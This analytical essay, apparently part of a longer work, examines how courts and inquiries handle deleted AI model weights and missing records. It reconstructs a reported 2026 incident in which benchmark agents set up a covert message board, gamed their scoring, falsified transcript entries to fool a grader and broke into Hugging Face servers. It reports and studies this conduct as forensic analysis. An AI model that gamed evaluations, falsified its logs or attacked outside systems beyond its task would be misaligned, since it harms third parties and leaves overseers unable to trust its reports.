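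Neither their letter nor the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) mentioned weights. But the subpoena defined "document" by reference to Federal Rule of Evidence 1001, which covers numbers recorded in any manner, and that fairly describes a file of weights. If OpenAI had destroyed anything relevant, the subpoena also required it to name the person responsible and give the date, manner and reason. A court would need those facts to judge fault.

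The evidence must also be lost, which is harder to establish for a file than for a physical object because a copy may survive in a backup or on another company's servers. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Tesla said it did not have key data from the car, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer and showed that the car had sent the missing file to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. In August 2025 a jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million.

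The court then considers fault, where legal systems differ most, and relevance, meaning what the lost evidence could have shown. A developer that deletes a model's weights prevents its opponent from testing what the model can do, while one that deletes transcripts destroys the best record of what the model did on a particular day. A court would therefore be inferring too much if it treated the deletion of weights as proof of a particular attack. The court decides what it may conclude only after these steps, and the outcome can range from letting the jury hear about the loss to deciding the whole case against the party responsible.

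### Intent and carelessness

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs lost electronic information in US federal civil cases. A model's weights are computer files, so the rule would presumably cover them. The rule's text, which e-Discovery Team reproduces, lets a court act only if three conditions hold: the party should have preserved the information for current or anticipated litigation, it lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information can't be restored or replaced through further discovery, the process by which the parties obtain evidence from each other.

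If those conditions hold and the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. For example, a judge could stop a developer from relying on its own tests of a model it later deleted, because the other side can no longer repeat them. Harsher measures require a finding of "intent to deprive", meaning that the party lost the information to keep the other side from using it in the lawsuit. The judge may then presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case in the other side's favour.

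Before the present rule took effect in December 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed an adverse inference when a party lost evidence through negligence. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), in *Judicature*, lists the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits, and the D.C. Circuit in at least one circumstance. The leading case was *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), in which the Second Circuit reasoned that each party should bear the risk of its own negligence. The National Law Review notes that the committee that drafted the 2015 rule meant to reject that approach for electronic information. The committee argued that careless people lose helpful files as well as harmful ones, so a careless loss is weak evidence of what the file contained.

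The committee was right about probability, but the Second Circuit was concerned with who should bear the risk of lost evidence. The injured party is equally unable to test a model whether the developer erased it on purpose or by accident, and only the developer could have prevented the loss. Under the 2015 rule, a developer with sloppy storage risks less than one that keeps everything. The rule also doesn't change the law on physical evidence, so if a company carelessly scrapped a robot that had hurt someone, some federal courts could draw an inference against the company from the loss of the robot's body but not from the loss of its weights.

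Courts seldom have a confession of intent, so they usually infer it from timing or from a departure from normal practice. An automatic deletion policy is not a complete defence. In *Epic v. Google*, a competition case about Google's app store, the company had left staff to decide whether to save internal chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. The judge found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve them. In December 2023 he told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case.

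Other legal systems are stricter with a party that fails to produce evidence. Under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, if a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. The court does not need to find that the failure was intentional. But the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and it is unclear how courts will treat a model that the defendant has already erased. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would probably not cover a prototype that a developer ran only for its own research.

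### What a deletion does to the odds

In the example from the previous sections, an agent may have attacked an outside system without instructions, and an engineer's testimony raised the odds of this to 6 to 20, a probability of 23 per cent. Suppose the developer makes this claim and adds that it has deleted the model. A developer that invented the story would need an excuse for having nothing to show, and might report a deletion with probability 0.5. An honest developer would have reasons to keep its best evidence, and might report a deletion with probability 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.5, or one half, so the odds fall to 3 to 20, a probability of 13 per cent.

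Now suppose that the engineer makes the allegation against her employer's wishes and the developer denies it. The denial changes little, since the developer would probably deny the attack either way. But the developer has also deleted the model, and an inquiry might judge deletion twice as likely if the attack happened than if it did not. The odds of an attack then rise to 12 to 20, a probability of 37.5 per cent. Deletion lowered the probability in the earlier case but raises it here because it counts against whichever party had the model and deleted it.

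If the developer deletes every internal model after 90 days, the deletion was equally likely whether or not the attack happened. The ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 6 to 20 in both versions. An inquiry should therefore ask for the company's retention policy, and for proof that the company followed it, before it asks about the particular deletion. A company can also make its deletions more informative in advance. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily internally for as long as the company exists, so it could not call the loss of one of those models routine.

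Timing can matter more than the deletion itself. Suppose the developer erased the model the night after it received a letter like the one from the attorneys general. The chance of this might be 0.2 if there had been an attack and 0.01 if there had not. The ratio of 20 raises the odds of an attack to 6 to 1, or a probability of 86 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a rule that requires intent to deprive is a reasonable guide to the truth. Intent usually makes the ratio large, while carelessness leaves it close to 1. Even if the deletion was intentional, the developer might have been hiding something else, such as stolen training data, and the inquiry has to include that possibility when it estimates the 0.01.

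### When a state controls the evidence

International courts usually have no power to search a state's territory or seize its files, so they have had to decide how much they can infer without that evidence. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, killing more than 40 sailors. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). It argued first that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. Its main witness was a former Yugoslav naval officer, and the court treated what he had heard from others as mere allegation. The court held that such a grave charge needed more certainty than Britain had provided.

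Britain also argued that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania knowing. The International Court of Justice said that the presence of mines in Albanian waters did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But because a state's exclusive control over its territory can make direct proof impossible, the court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. The evidence showed that Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts sent to the coast by the court reported that lookouts posted there should have noticed the minelaying. The court concluded that Albania must have known and should have warned the ships.

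A developer controls its servers much as Albania controlled its coast, but an agent's attack from those servers does not prove that managers knew about it. An inquiry would need evidence equivalent to the lookouts, such as records of which alerts the monitoring software raised and who was on duty to read them. The comparison is imperfect because a national court can often order a company to hand over its files, and a court with that power has less excuse for relying on inference.

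In the same case, Britain also refused to produce evidence. The court asked for the destroyers' orders, known as XCU, because they might have shown that the ships were on a spying mission rather than an ordinary passage. Britain pleaded naval secrecy, and its representative said the orders covered only what to do if someone fired from the coast, which had not happened. The court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the ships' conduct showed, and found the passage lawful. This was defensible as a matter of probability, because navies keep their orders secret whether or not they are incriminating, so the refusal had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

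The court's caution is harder to defend in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide. Serbia had produced records of its Supreme Defence Council, which directed the army, with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the court to demand full copies, but the court refused, partly because Bosnia already had many documents from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The court noted Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw conclusions from the redactions, but did not say that it had drawn any. It then found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but had not committed it.

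The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, arguing that the refusal should have shifted the burden of proof or allowed the court to infer more freely. His objection is strong, because evidence on other points does not make up for a gap on the point in dispute. Bosnia had plenty of evidence about the killings, but the redacted records came from the body whose decisions in Belgrade were at issue. The court could at least have asked for the full copies before deciding what their absence meant.

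California's attorney general made a similar complaint when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports his allegation that the company answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has been open, and no court has tested the allegation. Rule 37(e) does not apply because the case is in a state court, but California's evidence code lets a judge or jury consider a party's wilful suppression of evidence.

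Arbitrators, whom parties appoint to settle disputes privately, have a more explicit rule. Many use the International Bar Association's *Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020). If a tribunal orders a party to produce a document and the party fails to do so without a satisfactory explanation, the tribunal may infer that the document would be adverse to that party's interests. Jeremy Sharpe, an international lawyer, proposed conditions for drawing this inference in *Drawing Adverse Inferences from the Non-production of Evidence* (2006). The party requesting it should first produce all its supporting evidence, which must be enough to make a basic case. The other party must have access to the missing document, and the inference must fit both the known facts and the document's likely contents. Under these conditions, nobody could establish that a secret model existed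 merely by demanding it and pointing to the refusal.

### When silence reveals bad news

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), reached a bolder conclusion than the courts did. Both economists studied an informed party that can prove what it knows or stay silent, but cannot lie. In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, by contrast, nobody can check a message.

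Suppose again that a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that each developer wants the regulator's estimate to be as low as possible. If the regulator assumed that silent developers had average models, with a danger of 0.5, every developer with a model below 0.5 would publish its test results. The undisclosed models would then range from 0.5 to 1, with an average of 0.75. Once the regulator raised its estimate to 0.75, developers with models between 0.5 and 0.75 would publish too, which would raise the average of the rest to 0.875. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the most dangerous model remained undisclosed. If it worked perfectly, the regulator could assume that any developer who refused to publish had a model of the highest possible danger.

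Some developers will stay silent if publishing their results harms them. Suppose that publishing gives away trade secrets, and a developer dislikes this as much as an increase of 0.1 in the regulator's estimate of its model's danger. If the danger is 0.8, publishing is as bad for the developer as an estimate of 0.9. The regulator already assumes 0.9 for developers that stay silent, so the developer gains nothing by publishing. In general, if the loss from publishing is equivalent to an increase of *c* in the estimate, developers stay silent when the danger is above 1 − 2*c*. If *c* is 0.25, half of them stay silent, and if *c* is 0.5 or more, all of them do, so the regulator learns nothing from their silence.

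Unravelling also fails if the regulator cannot tell whether a silent developer has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose half of all developers never tested their models and cannot prove that they didn't. Developers with bad results can then pass as untested. In the example above, every developer with a result worse than about 0.59 stays silent, and the regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is also about 0.59, only 0.09 above the average of 0.5.

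If deleting a model had no legal consequences, a developer with a dangerous model could erase it and then truthfully say it has no model to test. Requiring developers to keep evidence prevents this, as does requiring them to run tests and keep logs in the first place. An oversight body can also make disclosure less damaging by accepting results in confidence, which leaves developers fewer innocent reasons for silence.

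The audience also has to notice that something is missing. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), with laboratory games in which one player could reveal a number to another or withhold it. Players often withheld low numbers, and the other players guessed too high when they saw nothing. A committee that hears from five developers but receives only four safety reports can make the same mistake if it discusses those four and forgets about the fifth developer.

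### The balance of evidence and its completeness

Dale Nance, an American scholar of evidence, distinguishes in *The Burdens of Proof* (2016) between the balance of evidence and its completeness. The balance is how strongly the available evidence favours one side. Completeness is how much of the relevant evidence the court has, out of all that people could reasonably obtain. The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), noting that new evidence can add to what we know without making a conclusion more probable.

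Suppose two inquiries each put the probability of an attack at 75 per cent. The first has only heard two engineers. The second has read the transcripts, compared them with the victim's logs and questioned everyone on duty. If the first inquiry could get the transcripts by asking for them, it should do so before it reports, because they might raise the probability to 99 per cent or lower it to 5. A missing model makes the evidence less complete whichever side it would have helped, so incompleteness alone does not justify an inference against anyone.

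In *Adverse Inferences About Adverse Inferences* (2010), Nance argued that judges should deal with missing evidence mainly through orders and penalties, instead of inviting juries to guess what it contained. A penalty can make a developer hand over a model it is withholding, and jurors who are told to presume the worst may overestimate how much the model could have proved. But no penalty can bring back erased weights, and an inquiry that refused to make any finding without them would reward the party that erased them.

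When evidence is permanently lost, the inquiry should collect whatever other evidence it reasonably can and then decide. If a party was at fault for the loss, a court can penalise it, for example by treating a disputed point as established, but the court should describe this as a penalty and not as a finding about the model. An inquiry without penal powers can report both its conclusion and the loss of evidence. It might state that an attack was 37.5 per cent likely, that the developer had erased the weights, and that the transcripts for two of the seven days were missing.

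### Shutting a dangerous model down and keeping it

A developer can shut down a model that breaks into computers and still meet its duty to preserve evidence, because the model does nothing while its weights are stored on a disk. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve materials on the unreleased model and to stop the kind of test that had led to the attack, and OpenAI could do both.

Storing the model carries some risk, because someone might steal the weights or an employee might restart it for research. Cost is a much weaker reason to delete it. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The roughly 50 petabytes of data that OpenAI searched for incidents would equal the size of 25,000 such models. A developer might reasonably say it can't afford to keep every transcript forever, but it could hardly say that about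 one model involved in an attack.

Sealed storage is a compromise between deleting the model and leaving it running. The developer stops the model, makes an exact copy of the weights and records a fingerprint of the file, so that others can later check that nobody has changed it. It encrypts the copy and keeps it on a machine with no network connection. It can split the decryption key between itself and an outside custodian, such as a court-appointed expert, so that neither can open the file alone. The copy should include the system prompt, the scaffolding and the settings of the run, since the weights alone may not behave the same way. The custodian also needs a copy of the encrypted file, because otherwise the developer could erase the only one. Backups of the key's parts should be kept in separate places, because nobody can recover the model if the key is lost.

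In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took some of these steps with the prototype, which it says it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access (OpenAI, 2026). That reduces the danger, but outsiders can learn from the model only if they get access under agreed conditions. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports Senator Josh Hawley's complaint that outside assessors had been unable to query it. Since the model still exists, the remedy is to order the company to allow tests, and nobody should infer what the tests would show unless it refuses.

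Deletion may still sometimes be the right decision, for instance if a small company learns that thieves are inside its network and cannot move the weights to safety. Police face a similar choice with explosives, which they photograph and sample before destroying. A developer could likewise notify the other side, let an independent expert run tests and preserve the transcripts before deleting the model. Those tests cannot answer questions that nobody has thought of yet, but they would make it hard to claim that the developer meant to deprive anyone of evidence.

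### Rulings on AI evidence so far

The fullest record comes from the copyright litigation in New York, in which the New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles without permission. In November 2024 the publishers said that OpenAI engineers had erased search results that the publishers' experts had saved on a machine OpenAI provided. The publishers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change they had requested. The experts could repeat the searches with about a week's work. Rule 37(e) does not treat information as lost if a party can replace it, so the erasure could not have justified an adverse inference.

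On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats users had asked it to delete. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected that the order invaded the privacy of people uninvolved in the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September, and the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

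A preservation order that covers everything stops a party from choosing which evidence to lose, but it can seriously harm the privacy of people outside the case, here millions of users. Preserving model weights would harm privacy much less, because weights are not a collection of conversations, though a model can memorise some personal data. A court could therefore order a developer to keep a model for years with less hesitation than it should have about ordering it to keep users' chats.

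OpenAI had also deleted two sets of books used for training in 2022, before the lawsuits began. It first said it deleted them because it no longer used them, and later argued that its reasons were confidential between the company and its lawyers. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion, and OpenAI contested the order. The company's reasons matter because the date alone does not show whether it was clearing out unused files or expected to be sued.

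In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI. Crane-Newman reports in *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI* that they accuse the company of destroying millions of chat histories and hiding its ability to search its data for their articles. They rely on an OpenAI employee's testimony from April, which they say contradicts what the company had told the court. OpenAI calls the allegations false. The public filing leaves out the details of what the employee admitted, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the motion is.

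The two accusations need different remedies. If OpenAI hid its ability to search, the court can order the searches and make the company pay for the delay. If OpenAI destroyed chats, Rule 37(e) applies, and the court would have to ask whether those chats differed from the ones that survived. If the chats were lost at random, a sample of 20 million from the rest would still accurately estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. If the lost chats were more likely to contain articles, the sample would underestimate that rate.

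One possible sanction would stop OpenAI from relying on that sample. OpenAI opposed it on 14 August, arguing that it had not violated a preservation order (Moreno (2026), *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). By mid-November, no ruling on the sanctions motion had been reported, and the publishers were still waiting for a decision on whether they could win without a trial. That decision is not expected before 2027, according to The Standard's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* (2026).

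No published decision appears to have penalised a party for losing a model's weights. Courts considered what weights contain in two November 2025 cases, but the weights still existed in both. England's High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the weights did not store the photographs. A Munich court decided that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so contained copies of them.

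American authorities have more experience ordering companies to destroy models than to keep them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of GPT models that OpenAI trained on the newspaper's articles. If the court agreed while someone needed one of those models as evidence in another case, OpenAI would face conflicting duties. The judge could instead order the company to stop using the models and leave a sealed copy with a custodian until the other case ended.

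## Reconstructing an incident from records without the model

An inquiry that cannot run a model may still be able to read records of what the model did. An AI agent works through other computers, and its runs can leave transcripts, server logs and bills that survive after the developer has cut off access to the model. How much these records prove depends on which ones the inquiry can obtain and whether it can detect missing or false ones.

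### What investigators can learn at each level of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access covers the model's weights, its training data and settings, and the copies the developer saved during training. An investigator with this access can compare the weights with an earlier copy known to be sound, or look for the training examples that taught the model a behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indications of a cause, not proof, because the methods are approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce.

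Grey-box access means having the records of a deployment without the model. The records include the logs, the prompts, the documents the system looked up and the actions it took. The investigator uses them to reconstruct the order of events, then reruns whatever parts are available. In the invented case of the financial firm whose assistant promoted a fraudulent product, the firm found that a suspicious document in its database did not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its policy checks had run as configured. Both results narrowed down the cause, although the firm never saw the inside of the model.

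An investigator with black-box access sees only a system's inputs and outputs. The investigator can send the system many prompts and look for patterns, or train a substitute model to imitate it and study that instead. But the substitute may differ from the original in the respect that matters, and investigators have no agreed way to express how uncertain such findings are. If the developer has withdrawn the model, the investigator can't send it prompts and has to work from whatever inputs and outputs somebody saved.

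Even an investigator with full access to a system may be unable to reproduce an incident by rerunning it. A model's output is usually partly random, and the websites and documents that an agent used may have changed. If an agent attacks an outside system in 2 per cent of its runs, there is about a 36 per cent chance that fifty reruns will show no attack (0.98⁵⁰). Failing to reproduce an attack is therefore weak evidence that it never happened. Using a record of the original run avoids this problem.

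In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogue the traces an AI system leaves, from its first planning documents to its daily use. They advise investigators to treat the model as a last resort, because nobody has a reliable forensic method for analysing it. Ordinary paperwork, such as audits, test results and version histories, is usually a better place to start. It takes no special techniques to analyse and often helps to date other evidence.

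The catalogue was tried on the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The public file mentions 30 pieces of evidence related to the AI system. Of these, 26 were classified as documents about how the company ran and checked the system, such as its emergency braking procedures and its limits on driving hours. The other four came from the car's operation, including video and sensor measurements. None was the trained model, yet the investigators reached findings about the company and the safety driver. This is a single case, and a car crash leaves physical evidence that a computer break-in does not.

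The two papers may disagree less than they seem to about how useful the model is to an investigation. The developer in the invented case found the cause by connecting the behaviour to particular training examples, which it could not have done with the weights alone. Investigators who have good transcripts need the model most when they want to know whether the agent would do the same thing again.

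### The order in which evidence disappears

Computer investigators have long copied a machine's memory before its disks, because memory is lost when the machine loses power. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose collecting evidence from AI systems in a similar order, starting with what disappears fastest.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the chips running the model | New requests overwrite it, sometimes within one request | Almost nobody, unless the operator set up recording beforehand |
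| Full text given to the model, including retrieved documents | Usually gone when the request ends, unless someone logged it | The operator |
| Messages and tool requests in transit | Gone on delivery | Anyone who was recording the network traffic |
| Working memory of the server that runs the agent | Gone when the server restarts | The operator, though few tools can interpret it |
| Logs of requests and responses | As long as the operator keeps them, if it made any | The operator or developer |
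| Documents that the system can search | They change as people add and remove files | The operator |
| Saved records of the agent's actions, and its stored memory | Long, if the software saves them | The operator or developer |
| Weights and saved training copies | Very long | The developer |
| Training data and records of how the model was built | Longest | The original developer |

Investigators should first collect whatever evidence within reach is likely to disappear soonest, even if more durable evidence would prove more. If a regulator spends the first month negotiating for the weights, the operator's logs may expire in the meantime.

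The evidence that lasts longest is also the hardest for outsiders to get. A developer stores a model's weights and training data carefully because they are valuable, and it refuses to hand out copies for the same reason. The victim of an attack can see the agent's traffic only if it was recording at the time. An outsider who arrives a few weeks later is therefore too late to capture the traffic and must ask the developer for the weights and training data.

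This order holds only if nobody interferes. A developer can erase a set of weights in minutes, so even durable evidence is safe only while its holder wants to keep it. Copies of some records may exist elsewhere, though. Staeves and colleagues point to companies that rent out computers, which typically keep usage and billing records. These may be the only evidence left when the model is out of reach. They can show that someone ran a large job on a night when the developer says nothing was running, though not what an agent did.

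### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the most detailed public attempt to reconstruct an AI incident without the main model. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders examine its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and published their findings on 26 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

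The two sides had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning text, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had made for themselves. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not search the company's systems themselves or query the main model, which OpenAI said was closed to its own researchers too. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's terms, this was grey-box access, although the records were unusually rich.

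The investigators reconstructed the following events. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a secret string of characters. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness gives no way in. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same server. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages on that server.

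About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to calculate the secret strings without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they began looking for ways to fool it.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. Their reasoning text suggests that most hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Many stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

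About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

The investigators had far fewer records from before the attack. Agents had been leaving each other messages on the same software server in June, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. Two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server, which it says erased all of those messages. The company had a good security reason to switch, since an agent had gained administrator access to the old server. But the investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, and they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

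The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which investigators need to match an agent's actions to a victim's logs. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these times in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid each known time and predicted it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 predictions, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The worst was wrong by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so this test overstates the method's accuracy where they are sparse.

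### Testing whether records were missing

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a sensible start, but someone who sees only transcripts another party selected cannot know what the others contain, so the investigators' first draft said that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On the second visit, they measured the gap in the transcripts by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts held only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. It then assembled a new set of 1,196 transcripts, using a simple search for any agent that had accessed the board between 7 and 13 July.

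The investigators repeated the test with the larger set and traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. They traced another six to an agent in the set but not to a specific action, mostly because the agent's transcript ended too early or had lost a section when its computer reset. They could not trace the last message to any agent. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90 per cent of it.

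A sample of 100 is large enough to support roughly this conclusion. If only 90 per cent of the messages had an author in the set, the chance of missing no more than one author in the sample would have been about 1 in 3,000. At 95 per cent, it would have been about 4 per cent. The figure for recorded activity, 93 in 100, is less precise, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

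However, the test could only detect gaps among agents that wrote on the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would have been missing from both the sampled messages and the transcripts. The investigators found some agents communicating elsewhere, but judged this to be a small minority of the traffic. Another inquiry could also sample hostile requests from Hugging Face's logs and trace each one to a transcript.

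Agents could have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By the previous day, they had gained administrator access to the computers that ran it. The investigators thought tampering unlikely, because the attempts they saw to delete messages had failed and the agents had little reason to try. They lacked the transcripts from 19 July that could have settled the question.

### Transcripts with false entries

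At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained falsified records of an agent's tool use, showing a command or result different from the real one. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer they believed would read their transcripts, and the investigators found no sign that they meant to mislead human readers.

The investigators found only small experiments in falsification that were easy to recognise, but they would probably have missed skilful falsifications. Their search also failed to flag several cases they already knew about, so the true share is probably higher. The investigators answer that agents were unlikely to go from crude experiments to perfect forgeries without leaving some attempts of middling quality, and the search found none. This is a good argument, but it depends on how thoroughly they could search.

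The 7 per cent figure is the share of transcripts affected, not the share of entries that are false. Most of the transcripts were very long, and an affected one might contain only a few false entries among thousands of true ones. But false entries are not random, because an agent falsifies records to conceal particular actions. An inquiry can rely on transcripts for the general course of events, but it should look for independent confirmation of any action its finding depends on.

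Transcripts that incriminate an agent also deserve more trust than transcripts that clear it, because these agents had a reason to hide forbidden actions and no obvious reason to invent them. Suppose an agent that joined an attack would leave a clean transcript 10 per cent of the time, because of falsified or missing entries, while an innocent agent would leave one 99 per cent of the time. If an inquiry starts from even odds, a clean transcript lowers the probability of guilt to about 9 per cent. If guilty agents could falsify transcripts well enough to leave a clean one half the time, the probability would fall only to about 34 per cent.

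The best confirmation comes from a computer that the agent could not control. The agents had broken into many of Hugging Face's servers, so those servers could not provide it. A record that a separate machine signs as each action happens would be harder to falsify. The investigators could also compare the transcripts with the agents' reasoning text, and they found no sign that any agent had manipulated that text.

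### An AI model as the investigators' assistant

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that models process), so the three investigators could not have read them all in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it.

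Some of its errors went unnoticed for a while. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

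GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule that out and were not confident they would have caught it.

This problem affects some findings more than others. When the model matched a message to a transcript, a person could open the transcript and check the match. But the investigators also reported that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, and that only three to six of them considered alerting anyone. Those findings depend on the model having found every relevant passage, and a person checking its results would not see the passages it missed. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified tool records entirely. A later inquiry could have a second model from a different developer repeat the search.

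### Whether the investigation was independent

The terms of the investigation give critics reason to doubt that it was independent. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed scope left out the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

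OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to appear word for word, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. Senator Josh Hawley was right that outside assessors could not query the main model.

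The investigators reply that they took no payment and stand by their conclusions. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. This statement has some value because they could have refused to make it. If OpenAI had cut something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe the cut, the investigators would have had to say so in the statement.

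METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They also write that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. Few investigators would admit this if it were untrue, and it gives readers reason to worry about what they left out or softened.

The investigators seem to have judged the evidence for themselves, but OpenAI controlled which evidence they saw and what they could publish. Readers can therefore put considerable trust in the findings that embarrass OpenAI, such as the finding that agents knew the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. But if the report doesn't mention a problem, that is very weak evidence that the problem didn't exist.

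OpenAI's handling of the missing transcripts is evidence in its favour. It could have let the investigators publish based on 30 per cent of the activity, but it confirmed the embarrassing figure and invited them back to see the rest.

### What METR asked for and what it got

In a post on 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR described what an independent investigation of this kind of incident should cover. The first six of the seven agreed questions closely match questions in that post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreed questions leave out three other topics from the post.

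| What METR wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| An account of the models, instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and cooperation | All six in scope |
| Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | Out of scope |
| Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| How the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it | Out of scope |
| Broader data to show that the records were complete (requested 3 August) | Not at that stage; OpenAI said collecting it would take substantially longer |
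| A revised request for such data (13 August) | Most of it, within two days |

Transcripts from a single week are least useful for the three excluded topics. Investigators would want to run the model in new situations to find out whether the agents would have done something worse, and they would need its training records to explain how the behaviour arose. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI may use a similar model again would need both answers. METR could only ask for access to the model and its training records, but an official investigator with legal powers might be able to require it.

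### Anthropic's incidents

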